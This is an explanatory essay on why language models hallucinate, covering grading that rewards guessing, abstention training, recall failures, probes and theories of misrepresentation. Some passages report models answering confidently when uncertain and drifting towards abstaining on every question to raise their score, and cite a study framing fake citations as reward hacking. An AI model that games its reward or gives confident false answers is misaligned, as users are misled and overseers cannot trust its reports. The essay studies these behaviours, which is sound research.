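In the theorem, the facts a model saw just once serve only to estimate how many facts it never saw. The theorem doesn't imply that the model gets the facts it saw once wrong. To show that the bound is nearly the best possible, Kalai and colleagues describe a learner that memorises every birthday in its training text, including those that occur once. It still gives false answers at about the predicted rate, because it makes up random dates for the birthdays it never saw.

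Country capitals appear many times in the training text, so the share of these facts seen only once is near zero, and the bound doesn't imply any errors on them. Kalai and colleagues observe that models rarely get capitals wrong. Their theorem explains why a model invents the caretaker's birthday, but not why it names Sydney as Australia's capital.

Kalai and colleagues admit another gap. Books and articles are usually mentioned many times, in catalogues, CVs and other people's footnotes, yet models have often invented references. The researchers suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. They explain letter-counting errors similarly. Asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. It receives the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as eight letters. A later model from the same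 company, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out before answering and counted one. DeepSeek-V3's mistake came from lacking a suitable way to work with the word rather than from missing a fact about the world.

### Models that make no mistakes

Kalai and colleagues dispute the common claim that language models will inevitably hallucinate. A program that answers "I don't know" to everything never gives a false answer, they point out, and neither does one that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and abstains from everything else. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary for general readers, also gives the reason that a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

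The theorem accounts for these programs through δ. If the training source always answers a question and the model always abstains, the model puts all its probability on a response the source never gives, so δ is 1 and the bound is negative. Such a model makes no mistakes, but it predicts text very badly, so pretraining would move it away from abstention.

Missing knowledge therefore leads to a mistake only if the model also answers. In pretraining, the model learns to answer from the writers of the text, who nearly always give a date after writing "she was born on". Adding more text in which writers admit they don't know something would not solve the problem. The ideal learner in the proof abstains on each question exactly as often as the writers did, but the gaps in the writers' knowledge are unrelated to the gaps in the model's.

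The theorem's assumptions don't fully hold in practice, because training text contains errors and users ask questions unlike those in the text. Kalai and colleagues expect both differences to raise the rate of false output. They also report that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the predicted relationship between facts seen once, calibration and false output.

Later theoretical papers examine how widely such results apply. *Innovation* (2026) considers an earlier version of the bound, published by Kalai and Vempala in 2024, which did not cover questions or abstention. That bound becomes vacuous once the training text is large enough, unless one adds an assumption about how probable the various facts are. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies an abstract model in which a program sees examples of an unknown language and must eventually stop producing wrong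 strings. In this model, allowing the program to keep producing wrong strings at some limited rate lets it generate some collections of languages that it otherwise could not, and higher permitted rates add still more.

Models that lack the same knowledge can differ greatly in how often they give false answers. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented microbe names, using a prompt that allowed "NA" for unknown species. The rate of false answers ranged from 0.5% for OpenAI's gpt-5-nano to 92% for Meta's llama-3.2-3b-instruct. Differences in knowledge about the microbes can't explain this range, because the species don't exist. Readiness to guess may not be the only cause, since some models may have been better at noticing that a name looked invented.

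### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when its knowledge runs out. Kalai and colleagues also argue that common ways of grading discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 0.3 chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Even a blind guess at the caretaker's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so abstaining is never the best choice under this rule.

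With a penalty for wrong answers, guessing can lower the expected score. If a wrong answer loses k points, a guess with a 0.3 chance of being right scores 0.3 − 0.7k on average, which is positive only if k is below 0.43. In general, guessing raises the expected score when the chance of being right exceeds k/(1 + k). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3 and 90% for 9.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has other models grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" would probably score 3 or 4, as an unhelpful reply, while a fair reply with factual errors could score 5 or 6. Developers use test scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, so what the tests reward can shape a model even if it never trains on them.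 Post-training on ratings also rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The comparison appears in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their work that *Nature* published.

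| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the first comparison, o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, although it gave almost four times as many false answers. With a penalty of one point per error, o4-mini would have scored −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −5, while a program that always abstained would have scored zero.

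The GPT-5-mini results are also good evidence that a lack of knowledge is not enough to cause a mistake. With the same weights, adding one instruction raised the share of false answers from 21% to 77%. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, so without the instruction GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained from questions it would have got wrong.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it is not. In February 2026 they tried this with a simple safeguard against false answers. A model answers twice, compares the two answers and abstains if they disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, and three other leading models of the time also lost accuracy. When the question stated the scoring rule,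 the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty tested.

But stating the rule did not make the models follow it well. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain from every question. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a test of open models under stated scoring rules, distinguishes abstaining more often as the penalty rises from abstaining at the right point.

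A guess in this kind of exam partly resembles Descartes's assent to what one does not understand, and his resolution never to judge without a clear idea partly resembles a very high penalty for error. But a student who fills in a blank to gain a mark need not believe what she writes, so she may not have judged at all in Descartes's sense. His standard is also fixed, whereas the threshold for a sensible guess depends on k and is zero when errors carry no penalty. Finally, Descartes blames the person who judges because that person's will was free to hold back, whereas a model's readiness to answer comes from a training process that other people designed and graded.

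### Training a model to abstain

Kalai and colleagues name two causes of false answers, the inability to retrieve a fact and the reward for answering anyway, but they don't test them separately. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) accepts their argument and adds an experiment meant to separate the two causes. The experiment compares questions about obscure but real publications with questions that have no answer. A model can retrieve about equally little for both, but the honest reply is different, so the comparison varies the incentive while keeping ability nearly constant.

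*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) isolates the incentive in another way, by using reinforcement learning to train the same model under two different rewards. For each question, the program samples a group of answers, scores them and makes those that beat the group's average more probable. One version gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. If a group consists of one false answer and one "I don't know", both score −1 and neither becomes more probable. The other version gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a false answer, so in the same group the abstention beats the average and becomes more probable. If the group also contains a right answer, that answer becomes more probable and abstention can become less probable. The second reward therefore encourages abstention most on questions that the model keeps getting wrong.

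The results below are averages over four sets of factual questions, which Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, answered without access to search.

| Training | Right | False |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1% | 53.1% |
| Further training on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% |
| Reward of +1 or −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| Reward of +1, 0 or −1 | 31.0% | 20.5% |

In the second and third rows, the model had stopped abstaining. Further training on correct answers even lowered its accuracy, although every example was true. The last two rows differ only in the reward, and changing it cut false answers by two thirds but lowered accuracy by about six points. A second small model, from the Qwen family, showed the same pattern. This is the clearest evidence that rewarding guesses causes false answers, though it comes only from small models and short questions with a single right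 answer.

Wei and colleagues also tried a more direct method, in which they sampled 256 answers to each training question, replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" wherever none was right, and trained the model on the result. This lowered the Llama model's rate of false answers, but only to 33.5%, and its accuracy fell to 19.9%, so the model had learned to withhold many answers it could have given correctly.

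Rewarding abstention can also teach a model to answer "I don't know" to everything. *KARL* (2026) describes this "abstention collapse" under fixed rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Once every sampled answer to a question is an abstention, they all score the same, so none beats the average and learning stops. A model might drift towards abstaining because it can raise the score. The released Llama model gave more wrong answers than right ones, so abstaining from every question would have raised its score from −21 per hundred questions to 0. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining and found that moderate values cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

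### Associations that override the prompt

Some false answers fit neither half of Kalai and colleagues' argument. For example, when someone wants to visit a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive, many models recommend walking because the distance is short. The car has to be there, and the question contains enough information to work that out.

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) attribute such errors to associations so frequent in the training text that they override the evidence in the prompt. On 500 everyday questions of this kind that they wrote, each with two options, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 36.4% for DeepSeek V3.2. In a second test, models had to choose between two similar scientists after reading a description that fitted both and then one fact that ruled out one of them. Error rates on these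 2,925 questions ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, and many of the errors involved facts that the model stated correctly when asked separately. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, no model's error rate exceeded 3.4%.

The evidence that the models make these errors is stronger than the evidence that frequency explains them. Hu and colleagues could not see the models' training text, so they did not measure how often any association occurred in it. Their mathematical argument also assumes that the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two candidates, which is close to what the argument is meant to explain. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so a simple preference for famous names does not fit the results. Hu and colleagues suggest that the errors come from narrower associations, such as those between a particular person and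 a prize or an institution. Gemini helped write the questions, so its low error rates deserve some caution.

Rewarding a model for abstaining would probably do little to prevent errors like these, because it works only if the model is less confident in its false answers than in its true ones. When Hu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on the scientists, it was often confident in its wrong choices. Methods that check whether a model's repeated answers disagree, like the safeguard in the SimpleQA experiment, were only slightly better than chance at separating its right choices from its wrong ones.

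## Knowledge that is missing and knowledge that is not recalled

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, models that confused two scientists could often correctly state the fact that distinguishes the two when asked for it separately. The fact was in the weights, but the model did not use it in the original answer. Researchers call such a fact encoded, and a false answer about an encoded fact is a recall failure. To distinguish a recall failure from a false answer about a missing fact, researchers need to ask more questions or examine the model's internal activity.

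### Asking again in another setting

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, sorted trivia questions by how reliably a model answered them. They asked each question six times in a neutral setting, after three correctly answered examples. The model generated one answer by taking the most probable token at every step and the other five by picking tokens partly at random, so less probable answers could also appear. They treated a fact as missing if the right answer never appeared and as known if it appeared all six times. They set aside the questions in between, where the cause of an error is harder to establish.

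They then repeated the known questions in four settings meant to provoke errors. One began with an instruction to be factual and precise. In another, an invented character asked for help with very hard questions. A third described a weak student called Bob, who needed only half marks and was better off guessing than leaving a blank. The harshest setting placed three other questions with wrong answers, such as helium for the element with the symbol H, before the real question.

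The three models, which had 7 to 9 billion weights, answered 4% to 24% of the known questions incorrectly, depending on the model, the question set and the setting. They made the most errors when given wrong examples, but they still got 4% to 12% wrong when instructed to be factual. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal in the neutral setting but named the Arctic fox after the instruction to be factual. The instruction may not have caused all of these errors, because this setting had only one worked example, while the neutral one had three.

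Simhi and colleagues then added a sentence asking the model to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text". This corrected between 9% and 51% of the false answers about known facts, but only about 1% to 3% of those about missing facts. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers sorted the facts, because they counted a fact as known only if the model could already state it under a plain prompt. The distinction still matters in practice because better wording can help the model recall a fact it has stored, though here it usually failed to, but cannot supply a fact that the weights do not hold.

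The errors were also specific to each model. When two models both knew the answer to a question but at least one got it wrong, both got it wrong in only 10% to 36% of cases. If the questions were simply confusing, the overlap should have been larger.

### Ranking answers the model never gives

A model may know a fact and still repeatedly fail to state it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures knowledge by how a model ranks possible answers rather than by which one it gives. It pairs every right answer to a question with every plausible wrong one and counts the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. If a model asked for Australia's capital gives Sydney a probability of 0.6, Canberra 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1, then Canberra ranks above Melbourne but below Sydney, so the model scores one half on that question.

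Some of the scores came from the model's output, such as the probability that it would write a given answer, or the probability that it would say "True" when the researchers asked whether the answer was correct. Others came from the model's hidden states, which are long lists of numbers it computes between receiving a question and predicting the next token. The researchers trained a probe, a small separate program, to predict from these numbers whether an answer is right. If the probe ranks answers better than any measure based on the output, Gekhman and colleagues say that the model has hidden knowledge.

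They tested three models, again with 7 to 9 billion weights, on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one if it was missing. The probe ranked answers better in every comparison, by 40% on average. This is a relative improvement, such as from ranking 50% of the pairs correctly to ranking 70% correctly, and does not mean that 40% of the facts were hidden. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma and 14% for Meta's Llama.

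One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. Gemma never wrote the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked that answer first. For about 7% of all questions, a model never produced a right answer, but the probe ranked the right one above every wrong one. Even a very long run of failures is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a fact.

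But ranking an answer first is easier than recalling it. A student who has never heard of the right answer can sometimes find it in a list by ruling out the rest. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465 out of 1 and ranked it first because the other answers scored even lower. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21% to 24%. Accuracy would have reached 32% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

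### What a probe can show

A probe trained on examples labelled true or false may learn to detect something that merely correlates with truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt an earlier probe for true statements. It correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements about science, depending on the model layer it read. On negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy fell to 37% to 41%, which is below chance. Adding negated statements about companies to the training examples raised this only to 53% to 60%. A probe that reacted to familiar pairings, such as the earth and the sun, would produce much the same pattern.

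A probe may also pick up features of the question instead of the model's memory. Some questions are easy for every model, so the topic alone can help predict a right answer. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) controls for this by predicting one model's correctness from another model's hidden states. If those states predict it as well as the model's own states do, the probe is probably picking up features of the question.

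A model's hidden states may contain accurate information that plays no part in its answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a task with about 50 possible answers in which a probe recovered the right answer from the hidden states in 74% of the trials the model got wrong. To show that a model uses such information, researchers would have to change it and see whether the answer changes too.

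Sometimes a model's output scores show knowledge that its answers don't, so no probe is needed. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half the conclusions did, but the model answered "YES" every time. Given one valid and one invalid conclusion, a probe would score the valid one higher 96% of the time. The gap between the model's own scores for "YES" and "NO" was almost as informative. It always favoured "YES", but it would be wider for the valid conclusion 89% of the time. Requiring a wider gap before counting an answer as "YES" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

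This experiment tested reasoning from premises in the prompt, not memory for facts. A misplaced cut-off also can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because that gap depends only on how the answers are ranked. Another of Villuri and colleagues' results is more troubling for *Inside-Out*. When models wrote their own answers, ten surface features of the text predicted correctness at least as well as hidden states did. A probe that seems to find hidden knowledge may therefore have partly learned what right answers tend to look like.

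### Encoded facts in the largest models

Outside researchers can't train probes on commercial models whose weights are private. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used only questions and answers in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, so they could test 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In their title, an empty shelf is a fact the model never stored, and a lost key is a stored fact it can't recall.

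The study used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had encoded a fact, the study gave the model the article's text up to the answer and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. The fact counted as encoded if the model was right more than half the time on at least one of these tasks.

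The researchers tested whether the model knew the fact by asking it four questions without showing it the article. Two followed the article's order (where did Oasis play its first concert?), and two reversed it (which band played its first concert at the Boardwalk?). The fact counted as known only if the model was right more than half the time on all four. They asked these questions both with and without "thinking", in which a model writes intermediate text before it answers. After grading more than four million responses, they gave each fact one of five profiles.

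| Profile | Reproduces the fact in its original context | Answers all four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking |
| Encoding failure | No | No |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts, and even with thinking they failed on 11% to 12%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not encoded fell from 85% in the smallest model (1 billion weights) to 23% in the largest (27 billion). As the models grew, recall failures made up more of their remaining errors, and storing more facts did not automatically make a model better at recalling them.

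The tests make some gap between encoding and knowledge likely, because passing one of two tasks is easier than passing all four questions. If a model passed each question on 92% of the facts, and its failures were independent, it would pass all four on only 72%. The article's text may also help a model guess, though Calderon and colleagues chose facts that were hard to guess and did not allow thinking in this test. The size of the gap is therefore less informative than the pattern of the failures. The rarity of the fact and the direction of the question made a significant difference, while rewording the question did not.

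### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, taken from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, taken from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63% of the rare ones and 85% of the popular ones. Earlier researchers had usually attributed errors about rare facts to a model's limited capacity to store them. In the largest models, these errors seem to come mostly from failures of recall, at least for facts that Wikipedia records.

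Researchers have similarly reinterpreted the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fails when asked about B. The failure is less surprising given that training on "The capital of Australia is Canberra" gives the model no practice at predicting "Australia" after "Canberra". Many took the reversal curse to mean that models store facts in one direction only.

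Twelve of the 13 models in the 2026 tests did worse on reversed questions. GPT-5, for example, recalled 83% of encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. But when the questions came with four possible answers, the reversed ones were no harder, and nine models did better on them. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models associate the two parts of a fact in both directions but have trouble recalling the fact in reverse.

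The multiple-choice result has another possible explanation. When Oasis is among the options, a model can recall the fact in the direction it learned it, from Oasis to the Boardwalk. It may not have stored a link from the Boardwalk to Oasis. On either explanation, the fact isn't missing, and a better prompt can bring it out.

Thinking can do this without any help from the user. It recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that models designed for thinking could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. It helped most where direct recall was weakest, and it cut GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from nine points to two. Thinking does not change the weights, so the extra text must have helped the model either recall what it had stored or work out the answer. Calderon and colleagues think better recall is the more likely explanation, because these facts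 need no chain of reasoning. They also found that correct answers became more consistent with thinking, which suggests that the gains did not come merely from more varied answers, some of them right by luck.

These results cover facts from Wikipedia, so they don't show that large models have encoded 95% of all facts. Developers probably feature Wikipedia prominently in the training text, and even its least visited pages describe subjects that someone thought worth an article. The benchmark also kept only facts with a single answer that a web search could confirm. It mostly leaves out family histories, local events and the birthdays of private individuals. The results therefore do not conflict with Kalai and colleagues' lower bound, which is based on facts that never appear in the training text.

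It is also debatable whether an encoded fact counts as known. Some people can recall a line of a song only by singing the song from the beginning. They have retained the line but may be unable to give it when asked for it on its own. Calderon and colleagues do not count such facts as known, while the ranking measure in *Inside-Out* might.

### Testing the two wrong answers

To find out why a model named Sydney as Australia's capital, a researcher could ask the question several times in new conversations, have the model complete an encyclopedia article about Australia, and let it think before answering. If the model reliably produces "Canberra" in any of these tests, it has encoded the fact, and "Sydney" was a recall failure. For a large current model, a recall failure is much more likely than missing knowledge, because such models have encoded most facts even from little-read articles, and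 Canberra appears in a great many documents. Something earlier in the original conversation, such as a quiz with wrong answers, may have caused the failure.

Even if a model reliably answers "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital, its weights may also hold a strong association between Sydney and the word "capital", which leads it to answer "Sydney" under some wordings. Asking the question in many different ways would show how often this happens.

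A model would fail all these tests on the caretaker's birthday, since there is no article to complete and no stored date to recall by thinking. But a test that accepted one right answer in 1,000 samples could suggest that the model knew the date. A model that spread its guesses evenly over the year would give the true date at least once in that many samples about 94% of the time. Requiring the model to answer correctly six times out of six, or to rank the true date above every wrong one, guards against most lucky guesses.

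Failed tests can't prove the birthday is missing, because a better prompt or probe might still find it. We can be confident it is missing only because we know nobody published it. For most real questions, nobody outside the company knows exactly what was in the training text, so a claim that a fact is absent from a model is less certain than a claim that it is present.

### Slips and errors of judgement

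People also give wrong answers when they know the right ones. Falk (2020), in *Artificial Stupidity*, borrows the cognitive scientist Don Norman's distinction between slips and errors of judgement, which Norman calls mistakes. In a slip, someone aims at the right thing but fails to do it, and usually notices quickly. In an error of judgement, someone aims at the wrong thing because they have misread the situation. Norman thought experts' errors of judgement were especially dangerous, because a wrong diagnosis from an expert usually still sounds intelligent.

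Falk connects this with Kant's distinction between people who lack the concepts a situation calls for and people who have the concepts but misapply them. Falk treats a slip as a lack of concepts, which doesn't seem right. The tired Australian who says "Sydney" has every concept she needs and knows the answer, so her slip is closer to a recall failure.

The invented birthday is more like an error of judgement. The model has learned how people answer questions about birthdays, and it answers this one the same way when it should decline. Falk's example is GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014 that put every picture into one of 1,000 categories. Small changes to a picture can make such a system confidently give an absurd label. It has no way to judge whether a picture belongs in any of its categories, whereas a present-day language model can at least decline to answer.

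People often show that an error was a slip by correcting it, but a model's correction is harder to interpret. If a user objects to "Sydney" and the model apologises and switches to "Canberra", it may only be doing what post-training taught it to do when users complain. An answer of "Canberra" in a new conversation, where nobody has hinted at a mistake, is better evidence of a slip.

### Knowledge that does not guide behaviour

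Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, thinks the problem is more fundamental than occasional failures of recall. He observes that a chatbot can recite the rules of chess perfectly and then make an illegal move. In his view, the recited rules never guide its play. It learned to recite them from texts about the rules and to play from records of games.

Broersen supports this with a thought experiment. Suppose developers trained a model on chess books that state the rules wrongly but contain only legal games. The model would state the wrong rules and play legal moves, and nothing in it would detect the contradiction. He argues that if a model's statements and behaviour can conflict so completely, one is not the basis of the other. They usually agree in existing models because the people who wrote the training text knew the rules and followed them. More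 training would make them agree more closely without connecting them. He explains hallucinations similarly, as text that keeps following familiar patterns of language after its content has gone wrong.

One objection is that people also fail to act on what they know. Broersen replies that a person who learns that their behaviour conflicts with what they know will explain the conflict, change their behaviour or revise their beliefs, whereas a chatbot apologises and may repeat the error. People often do respond as Broersen describes, but they also apologise and repeat their errors.

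His account explains false answers less well than it explains chess. He measures what a model knows by what it asserts, and he accepts that the two cannot differ when it comes to telling the truth. On that assumption, a model that answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital does not know that the capital is Canberra. But a model can fail to recall a fact only if it can know something that it does not assert on a given occasion, and the experiments with repeated and reworded questions suggest that it can.

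The thought experiment doesn't settle the matter either. It shows that training on contradictory books would produce a contradictory player, but not that training on consistent books would leave the rules and the play unconnected. If using the rules helps to predict the next move, gradient descent may well produce weights that use them. Finding out whether a particular model has such weights requires experiments.

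Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how consistent models' statements and decisions are with each other. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a party game, and social science experiments with results to predict. For each case, they gave a model 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. They inferred a single number from some of the answers, interpreted it as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. The predictions put the remaining answers in the right order 80% to 95% of the time for the most capable models, but weaker models were much less predictable.

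If statements and decisions came from unrelated patterns, one number should not predict both so well. Broersen could answer that human writers' beliefs and decisions also agree, and that the models have copied both. The experiment can't rule this out, but copying seems a less natural explanation here because the cases are individual patients, whose records probably never appeared in the training text beside a matching decision. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, also reports that larger models answer related questions more consistently. It cites earlier work as showing that a model consistently recalls and uses a fact once it has encoded it. That claim is too strong, because GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro often fail to do so.

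Broersen accepts that instructions in a prompt can guide what a model does. This matters more when models think before answering, because a model that writes out the rules of chess before choosing a move puts them into its own context, where they can affect the move. If a model makes an illegal move without this step, it may have the rules in its weights but fail to recall them when asked for a move, as with many other mistakes.

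## What makes a false answer the model's own error

A tree usually grows a narrow ring in a dry year. If insects strip its leaves in a wet year, that ring will be narrow too, and a researcher may take it as a sign of drought. Only the researcher is mistaken about the weather. A language model's false answer of "Sydney" might similarly mislead people without being the model's own mistake.

A system misrepresents something when one of its internal states is wrong about what it represents, by the system's own standard and not only an observer's. Bennett admired Spinoza for seeing how hard it is to explain falsehood in a mind that is part of nature. Language models raise the same difficulty because their internal states follow from the input and the weights by arithmetic, which is just as correct when a model names Sydney as Australia's capital as when it names Canberra.

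### A cow taken for a horse

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue for researchers who study the internal states of neural networks, uses the standard example of someone who looks out of a window at night and mistakes a cow for a horse. The person is in a brain state that normally occurs when a horse is in view. On a simple theory of meaning, the state means "horse" because horses regularly cause it. But cows at night regularly cause it too, so it should mean "horse, or cow at night". The animal outside is a cow at night, so on this theory the state is correct, even though the person has made a mistake.

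The simple theory can turn any error into a success by adding its cause to the state's meaning. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the meaning becomes a list joined by "or".

Measuring the correlation more precisely doesn't help. If the state occurs in 95% of encounters with horses and 2% of encounters with cows at night, those figures don't show which occurrences were wrong. The most frequent cause doesn't settle the meaning either. A deer may startle at a rustle in the grass a hundred times because of the wind and once because of a wolf, but its alarm is still about predators. Correlation also can't explain how a state represents something that doesn't exist. When a model invents a reference, the book it names never had any effect on the training text.

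Suppose researchers find a pattern in a model's hidden states that occurs with the correct capital for every country except Australia, where it occurs with Sydney. If the pattern means whatever it occurs with, it means "the capital, or Sydney in the case of Australia", and the model has made no error. The researchers will call it an error because they know the capitals. Probes have the same limitation, since the labels "true" and "false" in their training examples come from people. The dialogue adds that, in practice, a state that represents horses but is sometimes wrong looks the same in the data as a state with a mixed meaning.

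### Functions and malfunctions

According to the dialogue, Fred Dretske was the leading defender of theories based on correlation until he ran into this problem. He and Ruth Millikan then looked for a standard in functions, such as the heart's function of pumping blood. A failing heart still has that function, which is why we can call it failing. The heart also makes a thumping noise, but hearts did not spread among animals because of the noise, so thumping is not one of their functions.

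According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, the wider aim of these theories is to explain how a mental state can be about anything at all. They mainly propose that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and misrepresents when it fails in that function. If a brain state helped a frog's ancestors survive because it carried information about flies, then it represents flies in frogs today. When the same state makes a frog snap at a lead pellet, it misrepresents the pellet as a fly, because the state did not help the frog's ancestors survive by carrying information about pellets.

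Millikan derives such functions mainly from natural selection. Dretske also allows an animal to acquire them during its lifetime, when learning gives a state control over behaviour because of what the state indicates. Dretske's version matters more for language models, which have a training history but no biological ancestors.

Appealing to functions still leaves some ambiguity. The flies that fed the frog's ancestors were also small, dark, moving things, and the frog's brain state carried information about both. Snapping at the pellet is an error if the state's function is to indicate flies, or food, but not if its function is to indicate small, dark, moving things, since the pellet is one. Millikan argues that the function is to indicate food, because snapping benefited the animal only if the thing it caught was food. Other philosophers tie the function more closely to what the frog's eye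 can distinguish. The dispute about language models has much the same form, because facts about the world and facts about text nearly always occurred together in their training.

### Gradient descent as selection

Suppose that, early in training, some pattern of activity occurs slightly more often in passages about Australian politics than elsewhere. When such a passage continues with "Canberra", a stronger pattern would have improved the prediction. Gradient descent therefore strengthens both the weights that produce the pattern and the weights through which it raises the score of "Canberra". After thousands of passages, the pattern is strong and specific, because its connection with Australian politics improved the model's predictions. If the pattern later occurs in a passage about Austria, a defender of function-based theories can say that it has malfunctioned.

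On this view, researchers who want to know what a state represents have to look at both when it occurs and what training selected it for. They also need evidence that the state affects the output, since training can leave by-products, just as evolution left the heart's thump. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, is the most developed defence of the view that language models represent the world. Games provide some of the best evidence. In a summary of the paper, they point to models that learned only to predict legal moves in a board game. Some of these models encode the position on the board in a way that affects their next move, presumably because the position determines which moves are legal.

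One objection to the comparison with evolution is that natural selection works on a population whose members vary and reproduce, while gradient descent repeatedly alters a single set of weights. This difference seems less serious given that many function-based theories accept learning from feedback as a source of functions, and learning also alters a single animal. But the argument then depends on the theories that accept learning.

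Another objection is that selection of this kind is too common. Wojciech Kryszak, in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary, mentions the controllers that keep a furnace at a steady temperature. Engineers adjust a controller's settings until it works, so its internal states also exist because they succeeded. By the same reasoning, the controller would represent the temperature. A defender could accept that it does so in a modest sense, because Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that a system with representations has a mind, understands language or is conscious.

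A commenter on the dialogue doubts that error should be explained by functions. On this view, taking a cow for a horse is a mistake if it leads to bad predictions, for instance about what a flashlight would reveal. An observer who expects either a horse or a cow has made no mistake. The view also allows people to be wrong about stars and comets, which never mattered to their ancestors' survival. For a language model, though, the relevant predictions could be about Australia or about text. A model that answers "Sydney" and then predicts that the next sentence will mention the Opera House may well be right about the text.

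That choice is also the main difficulty for the argument from training. In pretraining, a state that favours "Sydney" works as it should when the text is the confused student's essay. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reject the argument that models cannot represent the world because they are trained only to predict the next word. They have a point, since evolution selects animals only for survival and reproduction, yet animals represent much else. But a frog has to catch real flies to survive, whereas a model can predict a false sentence well without representing the fact that the sentence gets wrong.

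### Four standards for one answer

Suppose a user asks an assistant for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Sydney". Whether this is an error, and whose error it is, depends on the standard used to judge the answer.

| Standard | Is "Sydney" an error? | Whose error is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the training text | Only if similar text usually continues with another city | The model's, as a predictor of text |
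| Approval by human raters | Only if the raters would mark it down | The model's if they would; if they approve, the false belief is theirs |
| Purpose of deployment | Yes in an assistant for factual questions, no in a tool that writes wrong options for quizzes | The deployed system's, by a standard that its makers and users set |
| State of the world | Yes, since the sentence is false | The model's only if one of its states has the function of tracking capitals |

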